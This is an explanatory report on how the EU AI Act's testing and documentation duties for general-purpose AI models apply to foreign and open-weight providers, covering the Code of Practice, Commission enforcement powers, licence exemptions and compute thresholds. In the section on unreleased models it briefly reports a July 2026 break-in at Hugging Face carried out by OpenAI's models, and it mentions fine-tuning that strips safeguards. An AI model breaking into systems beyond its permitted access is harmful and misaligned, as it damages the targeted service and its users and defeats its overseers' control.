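# Enforcing the EU's testing duties for general-purpose AI models against foreign and open-weight providers

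## What must providers test, and who enforces it?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through another regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most of the Act covers AI systems, finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, while Chapter V covers the general-purpose models on which companies build these products. Providers of the most capable models must test them for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. The duty applies wherever the provider has its headquarters and whether it sells the model or gives it away, but it is harder to enforce against a foreign provider or for a model that anyone can download.

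### Models, weights and licences

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many different downstream systems. The large language models behind chatbots are an obvious example. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission has published guidelines with a rough numerical test. According to the Commission's answers to questions about the guidelines, a model normally qualifies if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps of training). Training a model with one billion parameters takes about that much computation. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to count, and one below it may be general enough.

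A smaller group of models, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, is classified under the Act as having systemic risk. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine the model's output. A provider can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send queries through an API, a connection between programs. It can also publish the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, which makes the model open-weight, whatever its licence permits. The Act's "free and open-source" category is narrower. The licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution, and the provider must publish the weights together with information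 on the model's architecture and use. A model that anyone can download under a licence forbidding modification is therefore open-weight but not open-source. The Act's exemptions depend on the licence, while the practical trouble with copies comes from the weights being public. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers should release open-weight models, these models catch up with closed systems in a few months.

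### The duties in the Act

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended AI Act, lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models. Providers must write technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results, and supply it to the authorities on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 54, providers outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model carries systemic risk.

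Under Article 53, then, a provider records its tests. The duty to evaluate a model for systemic risk is in Article 55, and it binds only the providers of systemic-risk models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, part of a nonprofit's online guide to the Act, the core of the text is four points. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
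- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack.

The article does not specify which dangers to test for, what score would make a model too risky to release, or who should do the testing. It also does not require the provider to submit its results to anyone before release. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. But the provider can keep the documentation with the test results in its files until the authorities ask for it.

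### What the Code of Practice adds

The detail comes from the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Thirteen independent experts developed it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Only one of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security, concerns Article 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance.

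Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turn "evaluate the model" into a cycle that a signatory must complete before it places a model on the market:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk it writes scenarios of how the harm might come about.
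2. It analyses each risk, by gathering outside information, testing the model, and estimating how probable and how severe the harm would be.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.
4. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

The tests must be at least state of the art, and some must be open-ended so that testers can find behaviour they were not looking for. Samwald and colleagues prescribe no fixed set of tests but give examples: question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (testing by people who play the attacker), and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model's help. Signatories also run lighter, often automated tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points they choose in advance.

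The signatory also sets its own risk tiers. It must define them by capability, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. One company might set a tier at the point where a model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon, but others need not, because there is no common threshold. Each company must justify its choice to the AI Office. Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could improve safety if developers adopt it widely.

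Signatories also owe the AI Office much more information, much earlier, than the Act alone would require.

| When | What the provider does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of knowing the model will cross it | Notifies the Commission | Act, Article 52 |
| Within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release | Confirms its Framework, the company's standing policy on systemic risk, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days | Code |
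| By the day of release | Gives the AI Office a Model Report | Code |
| At least every six months afterwards, for its most capable models, with some exceptions | Updates the Model Report | Code |
| Two to 15 days after learning of its model's part in a serious incident, depending on the harm | Sends a first incident report | Code, giving detail to Article 55 |

The important item is the Model Report, in which the signatory explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It includes all the relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the scores themselves. The signatory also attaches any available reports from outside evaluators, or explains why it used none. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory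 may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it submits an interim version without delay. It may redact the report only where national security laws that bind it require this, which could matter for a developer whose government is concerned about what it tells foreign regulators. Under the Code, the signatory decides whether to release the model and does not have to wait for the AI Office's approval.

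The Code has no separate regime for models with downloadable weights, only scattered provisions. Safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks (further training that removes the safeguards), in a way that suits how the provider distributes the model. This standard is demanding for an open-weight release because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the input and output filters that a provider can apply on its own servers. Samwald and colleagues suggest, among other safeguards, withholding the weights at first and widening access in stages. After release, a signatory can monitor software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model.

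The commitment to guard a model's weights against theft necessarily ends when the provider publishes them. It also does not apply to any model less capable than one already available for download, so each strong open-weight release lowers the security that signatories owe for their weaker closed models. A signatory that finds its model's risks unacceptable must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", but Samwald and colleagues do not explain how anyone would recall weights that have already been downloaded.

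A provider may decline to sign the Code. Articles 53 and 55 allow it to show compliance by "alternative adequate means" instead, but it must argue that those means are adequate, and the Commission then assesses them. Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance either. Only European harmonised standards will create a legal presumption of compliance, once they exist, and only for the duties they cover. Signatories do gain lighter oversight. The Future of Life Institute points to the Commission's statement that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. A non-signatory owes only the duties set out in the statute. It does not have to produce a Model Report, so the AI Office may know very little about its model on the day of release.

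### Who enforces the duties, and since when

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a hybrid system in which member states and the Commission share enforcement of the Act as a whole. But Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V, which it exercises through the AI Office, so no national regulator can fine a provider for skipping its Article 55 tests. Others can only prompt the Commission to act. National market surveillance authorities may ask it to use its powers, and a panel of independent scientists may send the AI Office a formal alert about a risky model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that downstream providers, the companies that build a model into their own products, may complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55.

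The Commission has four main powers:

- Under Article 91 it may request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
- Under Article 92 it may evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, and may request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.
- Under Article 93 it may request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, mitigate a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has brought to light, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
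- Under Article 101 it may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or fails to comply with these requests, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that its first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and that it keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

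The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the full AI Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives three dates for the duties and their enforcement. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026, after a year in which the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported at the time that the powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change these three dates. A model that Europeans could already download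 in early 2025 may therefore circulate for two and a half years before its provider must comply.

The Commission directs all four powers at the provider: it can request documents, access to the model or the model's withdrawal, and fine a provider that refuses. A company with staff, customers and bank accounts in the EU has good reason to comply, but a company with none of these, whose model Europeans download from a website abroad, can ignore the requests. The Commission must then find other ways to learn what the model can do and to enforce a fine.

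Copies are a separate problem that even a willing provider cannot solve. Once the weights are public, people store them on their own machines, modify them and share them. If the provider or the AI Office later discovers a dangerous capability, the provider can remove its download link, but existing copies will still work.

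## When does a company outside the EU fall under these duties?

The testing duties apply to foreign companies because Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Commission therefore has to establish whether a model has reached that market and who brought it there.

Paragraph 1(c) also covers foreign companies whose finished AI system produces output that someone uses in the EU, but no such rule exists for models. If a Chinese company uses its own model in China to write a brochure that ends up in Lisbon, that alone does not make the company the provider of a model on the EU market.

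### Supply in the course of business

Whether a company outside the EU falls under these duties depends on two definitions. Under Article 3(9), placing on the market means first making a model available on the EU market. Under Article 3(10), making available means supplying the model for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free of charge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the fullest official reading of both definitions. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

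The word "first" means that a model enters the EU market only once. If a cloud company later offers the same weights to its own customers, the developer remains the provider. The European Commission also treats all the versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, whatever the provider calls them. In its answers to common questions, the Commission accepts that a version released today may therefore still have until August 2027 to comply, if it descends from a model that was on the market before the duties applied. Outsiders may need unpublished details of the training to tell whether a version qualifies for the later deadline, and a developer with no European office has little reason to volunteer them.

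The Commission says an open-source release can count as placing a model on the market, since commercial supply may be free. Whether it does depends largely on the circumstances of the upload. For general guidance, the Commission refers to its 2022 Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, which explains commercial activity as supply in a business-related context. The regularity of supply and the supplier's intentions matter, and an occasional gift from a hobbyist normally falls outside the definition. On any ordinary reading, a company that publishes weights to draw developers towards its paid API is acting in a business context, while a doctoral student who uploads a thesis project is not.

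It is harder to tell whether these duties apply to university groups and non-profit laboratories. When the Commission set its threshold of 10^23 FLOP, it disregarded models that such groups had trained purely for research, because it thought them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. Article 2(6) also excludes models that are developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A commercial laboratory will struggle to use that exclusion by calling its release a research preview, at least if the licence lets anyone build products on the model. Article 2(12) takes most free and open-source AI *systems* out of the Act, but it does not mention models, which have only the narrower exemption in Articles 53 and 54.

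### From an API to a model that never left China

The easiest case is an API that customers in the EU can use. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market. The developer is the provider, wherever its servers are. Doubt arises only if the developer tries to block users in the EU and some gain access anyway. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that the Commission has accepted in guidelines on the transparency of AI systems that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use should not be enough to trigger obligations. A model developer could argue for the same treatment, but according to the briefing it is unclear what a company must do to qualify.

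A developer that builds its own model into its own chatbot app and offers the app in European app stores has placed both the app and the model on the market. It therefore owes the duties for models as well as those for AI systems.

Most developers publish open models on Hugging Face, an American public repository. The Commission counts a first upload to such a repository, for direct download on the EU market, as placing the model on that market, and it treats the developer, not the repository's host, as the provider. This position is fairly firm, at least for a company, but a page that anyone in the world can open is not necessarily an offer on the *EU* market. Under the EU's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation, the test for ordinary goods sold online is whether the seller targets users in the EU, and a website that Europeans can merely visit does not meet it. The AI Act does not expressly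 extend this rule to models, and the Commission's guidelines do not mention targeting. A developer that documents its model only in Chinese and has no European customers could still plausibly argue in court that it has not placed the model on the EU market. That argument would not be credible from a developer that advertises the model's French and German and bills European firms for API access.

Suppose instead that a developer releases a model only in China and a German manufacturer builds it into a product. If the developer sends the weights to the manufacturer in Germany, it has supplied the model on the EU market and is the provider. But the manufacturer's subsidiary may obtain the model in Shanghai and build it into software that the group sells in Germany. The Commission holds that the model reaches the EU market with the software, and that the Chinese developer is its provider even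 though it never dealt with anyone in Europe. Otherwise companies could bring untested models into the EU by integrating them elsewhere first.

The legal basis is weaker in this case. The Commission relies on recital 97, under which the rules for models should also apply when a model forms part of a system. The Future of Life Institute finds this reading convincing but expects that it will have to be confirmed in practice. But Article 3(10) requires a supply on the EU market, and the developer's only supply took place in Shanghai. The Court of Justice has long held that a recital cannot justify departing from the operative text. The Commission can reply that it is interpreting "supply" for models built into products, not departing from the text. It may well win that argument, but a developer it rules against would have credible grounds for appeal.

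The most doubtful item on the Commission's list is a model that never leaves the company. Under the guidelines, a developer places a model on the market if it uses the model in internal processes that are essential for a product or service it provides to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. For example, a foreign laboratory might keep its strongest model on its own servers and use it to run a service for European customers. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are out of scope. Her example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, in which OpenAI says an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. The policy reason for covering unreleased models is that they can do harm. But it is hard to call it a "supply" when nobody else receives the model, and Article 2(8)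 excludes research and development before a model is on the market. A laboratory that used such a model only for its own experiments would have the stronger argument that the duties don't apply.

### Licences that exclude the EU

A developer can try to avoid the Act by keeping its model out of the EU market. The Commission recognises the exclusion if the developer has ruled out distribution and use on that market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including integration into products meant for it. If another firm nevertheless builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that firm becomes the model's provider in the developer's place.

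Some developers had written such clauses before the duties applied. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, published its Hunyuan-Large model in 2024 under a licence that does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta did not license the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 family to people or companies based in the EU, but it let Europeans use products that others had built with those models. Tencent's clause looks like the exclusion the Commission describes, but Meta's does not because it allows products containing the model to reach European users.

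Excluding the EU in a licence may not be enough to avoid these duties. Slaughter and May point to the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems, which suggest that a provider may not be able to rely on its terms of use alone. If the Commission takes the same line on models, it will look at what the developer does as well as what it has written. An exclusion in the licence has no effect if the developer sells API access to customers in Milan. The open-weight case is less clear, because a developer may sincerely want no European users and still leave the files on a site from which any European can download them. It could ask the site to block European visitors, though the Commission has not stated that it must.

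The transfer of responsibility also fits poorly with Article 3(3), which defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A firm that downloads finished weights and builds them into an accounting program has neither developed the model nor commissioned it. The Commission nonetheless treats the firm as the provider, presumably because someone has to hold the provider's duties. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, reach a similar result by a different route. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk AI system takes over the provider's duties, and they would apply the same rule to models by analogy. In their example, Prompt Company would become a provider by calling a model "PromptCompany-GPT", but not by using a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT". The rule is easy to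 apply, but a company could easily avoid it by leaving its own name off the model.

EU product law usually places duties on the firm that imports a foreign product, and the Act does the same for AI systems. For models, however, it regulates only the provider. When the developer is abroad, the Commission therefore has no firm in the EU to hold to the testing duties unless an integrator becomes the provider. If Europeans download an excluded model and run it for themselves, the guidelines do not identify any new provider.

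The consequences for an integrator could be severe. The accounting firm would need a copyright policy and would have to summarize training data it has never seen. If the model carries systemic risk, the firm would also have to evaluate it for dangerous capabilities. It could run many of the tests because it holds the weights, but it could hardly reconstruct how the developer trained the model. An effective exclusion clause therefore gives the Commission a provider it can enforce the duties against, but it also gives European firms a strong reason to avoid that role, and most would choose another model.

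### The one-third rule

A firm can also become a provider by changing a model. According to the law firm Orrick's briefing *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Act leaves open who is responsible after a modification. Recital 109 limits the duties to the modification but does not specify who bears them. Hacker and Holweg consider whether the recital concerns only the original developer or whether anyone who modifies a model may become a provider. They prefer the second reading because the original developer often knows nothing about what others do with its model.

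The Commission also takes the second reading, but holds that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

Ordinary fine-tuning rarely comes near that share. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. By that rule, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. A law firm might then fine-tune that model on 50,000 documents of 2,000 tokens each, going through them three times.

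| Training run | Tokens processed | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on 50,000 documents, three passes | 300 million | 3.6 × 10^20 | 0.002% |
| Much larger run on specialist text | 10 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.07% |
| Run that reaches one third | 5 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 33% |

The number of parameters appears in every row and cancels out, so the share is the ratio of the token counts. To reach one third, the law firm would need nearly 17,000 times as much computation as it used. On chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, its own run takes about 250 chip-hours, while a run that reaches one third takes more than four million, which is closer to the scale of training a model than of adapting one.

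If the modifier does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. If the original model's training compute was above the relevant figure, the substitute is lower than a third of the true amount, so a developer that keeps its compute secret makes the rule stricter for its European users. Even so, a firm would have to train an eight-billion-parameter model on roughly 700 billion tokens to reach the lower substitute.

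Reinforcement learning could bring a modification closer to the threshold. The model produces many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, which uses far more computation than training on documents. For systemic-risk models, the Commission counts the compute spent on generating private training data, including samples the firm discards. It concedes that few modifications may cross the threshold today and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

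A modifier that crosses the threshold has fairly little to document, only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and carry out the full testing duties. The Commission's reason is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risks.

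If a developer is excused only from foreseeing large changes, it presumably has to allow for small ones, below the compute threshold, in its own risk assessment. Small changes can be dangerous, because a short fine-tuning run may be enough to remove a model's safeguards. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If only original developers owed the testing duties, nobody would have to test the result. Hacker and Holweg would therefore combine the compute test with an assessment of whether the modification introduces or increases risk.

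The Commission has left itself some room to pursue small modifiers, since its underlying test refers to systemic risk and the one-third share is only an indication. But its published answers about the guidelines tell firms that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it equates with the one-third share. Pursuing a small modifier after that would be awkward. The company in China is still the only provider for almost every variant of a Chinese open-weight model in circulation.

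### May the EU make rules for companies abroad?

The usual justification comes from competition law, where the EU's courts have decided when European rules may govern conduct elsewhere. In *Gencor* (1999), the South African group Gencor and a British group wanted to combine their platinum mines in South Africa. The South African authorities had no objection, but the Commission prohibited the merger because of its expected effect on the world platinum market, including sales in Europe. Gencor argued that the EU had no authority to regulate South African mines. The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, rejected that argument and held that international law allows the EU to apply its merger rules where a merger will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU.

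The Court of Justice adopted the same test, which lawyers call the effects doctrine, in *Intel* (2017). The Commission had fined the American chipmaker €1.06 billion, partly over its arrangements with Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, to keep a rival's chips out of certain laptops. Intel objected that these arrangements concerned chips for delivery in China. The Court replied that probable effects in the EU were enough, and that Intel's strategy against its rival had to be considered as a whole. It upheld the Commission's jurisdiction but sent the case back to the lower court on other grounds.

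The effects doctrine matters less for the AI Act than for competition law. A developer that sells API access to a customer in Milan is doing business in the EU, and any state may set conditions for business on its own territory. Effects become important when the developer has done nothing in Europe, as with the model that a subsidiary obtained in Shanghai. The effect on the EU may well be substantial, since the Act's definition of systemic risk requires a significant impact on the EU market. It is also foreseeable, at least if the developer knew that its customer sold to Europe. It is less clearly immediate, because another company had to decide to build the model into a product and bring it to Europe. *Intel* gives the Commission only limited support here, because Intel was pursuing its own strategy, while the Chinese developer may have no European strategy.

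Critics object that this gives the EU too much power over foreign companies. Slaughter and May call the Act a potentially open-ended risk for providers outside the EU, especially small ones that cannot control where their output goes. They fear that some will withhold features or whole products from Europeans. Their main complaint is about the output rule for AI systems, under which a single post on European social media might bring a foreign provider into scope. But the worry extends to models, because the testing duties govern how engineers in Hangzhou evaluate a model and guard their servers, often before any European has used it. European developers would presumably complain if China demanded the same of them because a Chinese user had downloaded their model.

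Product regulators have always applied their rules to foreign companies that sell in their market. A foreign carmaker designs its cars to meet European safety rules, and nobody regards this as overreach, because the carmaker is free not to sell in Europe. This reasoning works well for an API, which a developer can close to European customers. It is weaker for downloadable weights, because the developer can forbid European use but cannot easily prevent it. A fair rule would therefore accept a good-faith clause excluding European use, backed by reasonable steps to enforce it, even if some Europeans ignored it. The Commission's guidelines are compatible with such a rule but do not guarantee it.

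Even if the EU is entitled to make the rule, it may not be able to enforce it. International lawyers separate the power to prescribe rules from the power to enforce them. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, which concerned whether Turkey could prosecute a French ship's officer for a collision on the high seas. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, gave states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad. But it held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it.

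*Gencor* and *Intel* concern the first power. They support a decision by the Commission that a developer in Hangzhou has broken Article 55, which it can enforce against the developer's assets in the EU, such as a subsidiary or a bank account. They do not allow Commission officials to search the developer's offices or seize its servers in China, and collecting a fine there would depend on the Chinese authorities.

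## When does an open-weight model lose the open-source exemption?

The open-source exemption spares a foreign developer some paperwork and the need for a representative in the EU, but never the testing duties. A provider loses the exemption if its licence is too restrictive or its model carries systemic risk. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider also has to test it, whatever the licence.

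### What an exempt provider still owes

The exemption in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) leaves two duties in place. The provider still needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rightsholders have refused to let others mine their works for data. It must also publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission reasons that an open licence reveals little about the training data or how the developer treated copyright, so openness cannot replace these two duties.

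Article 53(3), which requires providers to cooperate with the Commission, has no open-source exception either. The AI Office can therefore send questions to an exempt developer, but the developer does not have to keep technical documentation ready or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there to receive the questions.

| Duty | Open licence, no systemic risk | Restrictive licence, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, any licence |
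|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for downstream firms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative, for non-EU providers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The reason for the last column is in *Recital 104* of the Act's preamble, which states that transparency and an open licence are not enough to exempt a model that presents a systemic risk.

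### The licence test

A provider loses the exemption if its licence withholds any of the four rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission allows conditions that don't limit what people can do with the model. A provider may verify users for security reasons, as long as it does not reject people because of their country of origin. It may also require credit, and it may require anyone who redistributes the model to use the same or comparable terms. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* adds that a licence still counts as open if it lets people release their modified versions on proprietary terms.

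The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence: a limit to research or non-commercial use, a ban on redistribution, a requirement that users above a certain size get an extra licence, and a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses. A licence must generally allow use for any purpose, but the Commission accepts safety terms that are proportionate to a significant risk and based on objective criteria. It would probably accept a ban on developing weapons but not a ban on building a rival model.

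| Model | Licence | Term that matters | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | MIT | Users keep the copyright notice | Passes |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) | Apache 2.0 | Users keep notices and mark their changes | Passes |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | Alibaba's own | Businesses with over 100 million monthly users must request a licence | Fails |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) | Modified MIT | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2" | Probably passes |
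| Meta's Llama 4 (2025) | Meta's own | Companies with over 700 million monthly users must request a licence; people and companies based in the EU get none | Fails |

The licence for DeepSeek's V4 models is easy to assess. Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?* lists both models under the MIT licence, a short standard text that permits almost anything. Each Alibaba model needs its own assessment because the company has used both standard open licences and its own terms.

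Kimi K2's licence has an extra clause that applies only to companies above a certain size, which resembles the Commission's example of a disqualifying term. But the clause requires credit, which the Commission allows, and even the largest company can keep using the model without asking Moonshot for anything. The licence probably meets the exemption's conditions, though the Commission has not ruled on it.

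Meta's threshold of 700 million users counts against the exemption even though it affects only a handful of companies worldwide, because the test concerns the terms of the licence. Meta's refusal to license Llama 4 to Europeans also conflicts with the Commission's condition that access must not depend on where someone comes from.

A licence that meets the exemption's terms is not enough for the exemption. The developer must also publish information on the model's use alongside the weights. In the Commission's view, this information covers at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a product. A developer that uploads only the weights and an MIT licence therefore does not qualify.

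### Payment in money or data

The exemption also requires the provider not to charge for the model, and the European Commission interprets charging broadly. Charging includes combining free academic use with paid commercial use, requiring users to buy support, and hosting the model exclusively on a site that charges for access or shows paid advertisements. Optional paid services do not count. DeepSeek can therefore sell API access to a model and still claim the exemption, because anyone can download the weights for free instead.

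Using people's personal data can also count as charging for a model, unless the use is for the security and compatibility purposes that the Act's preamble permits. *DeepSeek*, an analysis that the Washington think tank CSIS wrote before the guidelines came out, suggested that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 might not qualify as open-source for this reason. The company's privacy policy allowed it to use personal data to meet its legal obligations and to perform tasks in the public interest, which goes beyond those purposes.

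The argument is stronger against DeepSeek's app than against R1's weights. The Commission asks whether accessing or using the model *requires* the collection of personal data, and someone can download R1 from a public repository and run it on their own machine without giving DeepSeek any data.

### Which models cross the compute threshold?

An open-weight model loses the exemption, whatever its licence, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP and it is presumed to pose systemic risk. The rule of thumb from the one-third test gives a first estimate of that compute. The European Commission endorses the rule for some dense models. Every parameter in a dense model takes part in processing every token, so the estimate uses the total number of parameters.

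Most large Chinese models are built differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, the network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Idle parameters perform no operations, so the estimate has to use the active ones:

C ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

This agrees with the Commission's more general method, which multiplies the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model underneath R1, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put V3 far above the threshold.

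The Commission's other method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at standard 16-bit precision. At the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its own examples, the total is about 5 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's chips probably achieved less than 50%, which would explain most of the gap between the two estimates. These outside estimates differ by half, more than the 30% margin of error that providers are allowed, but both put V3 well below the threshold.

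People sometimes treat a parameter count, such as 70 billion, as the dividing line. The Act contains no such line, and the published figures for some well-known open-weight models show why it would not work:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion (dense) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
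| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion (dense) | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% |
| GLM-4.5 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |

A dense model with 70 billion parameters crosses the threshold only after training on about 24 trillion tokens. Kimi K2 is well below the threshold, although it has a trillion parameters in total. Of these six models, only Meta's largest is presumed to carry systemic risk.

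The 2026 models are bigger, but their training token counts are missing. Turing Post lists 49 billion active parameters for DeepSeek V4-Pro, 13 billion for the smaller V4-Flash and 95 billion for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Dividing 10^25 by six times the active parameters gives the number of training tokens at which each model would reach the threshold. The last two columns apply the compute formula to 15 and 36 trillion tokens, roughly the range for the Chinese models above.

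| Model | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 | Compute at 15 trillion tokens | Compute at 36 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 128 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 34 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 17.5 trillion | 8.6 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

V4-Flash is almost certainly below the threshold. Qwen3.8-Max is probably above it, since Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens and is unlikely to have trained a much larger successor on less than half as many. V4-Pro could be above or below it. In the Kimi family, a successor with as many active parameters as K2 would need 52 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, and one with more active parameters would need fewer.

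If a model's main training run comes close to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, later training can push it over. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what training on it takes. If V4-Pro generated 10 trillion tokens of practice answers during reinforcement learning, generating them alone would add about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold.

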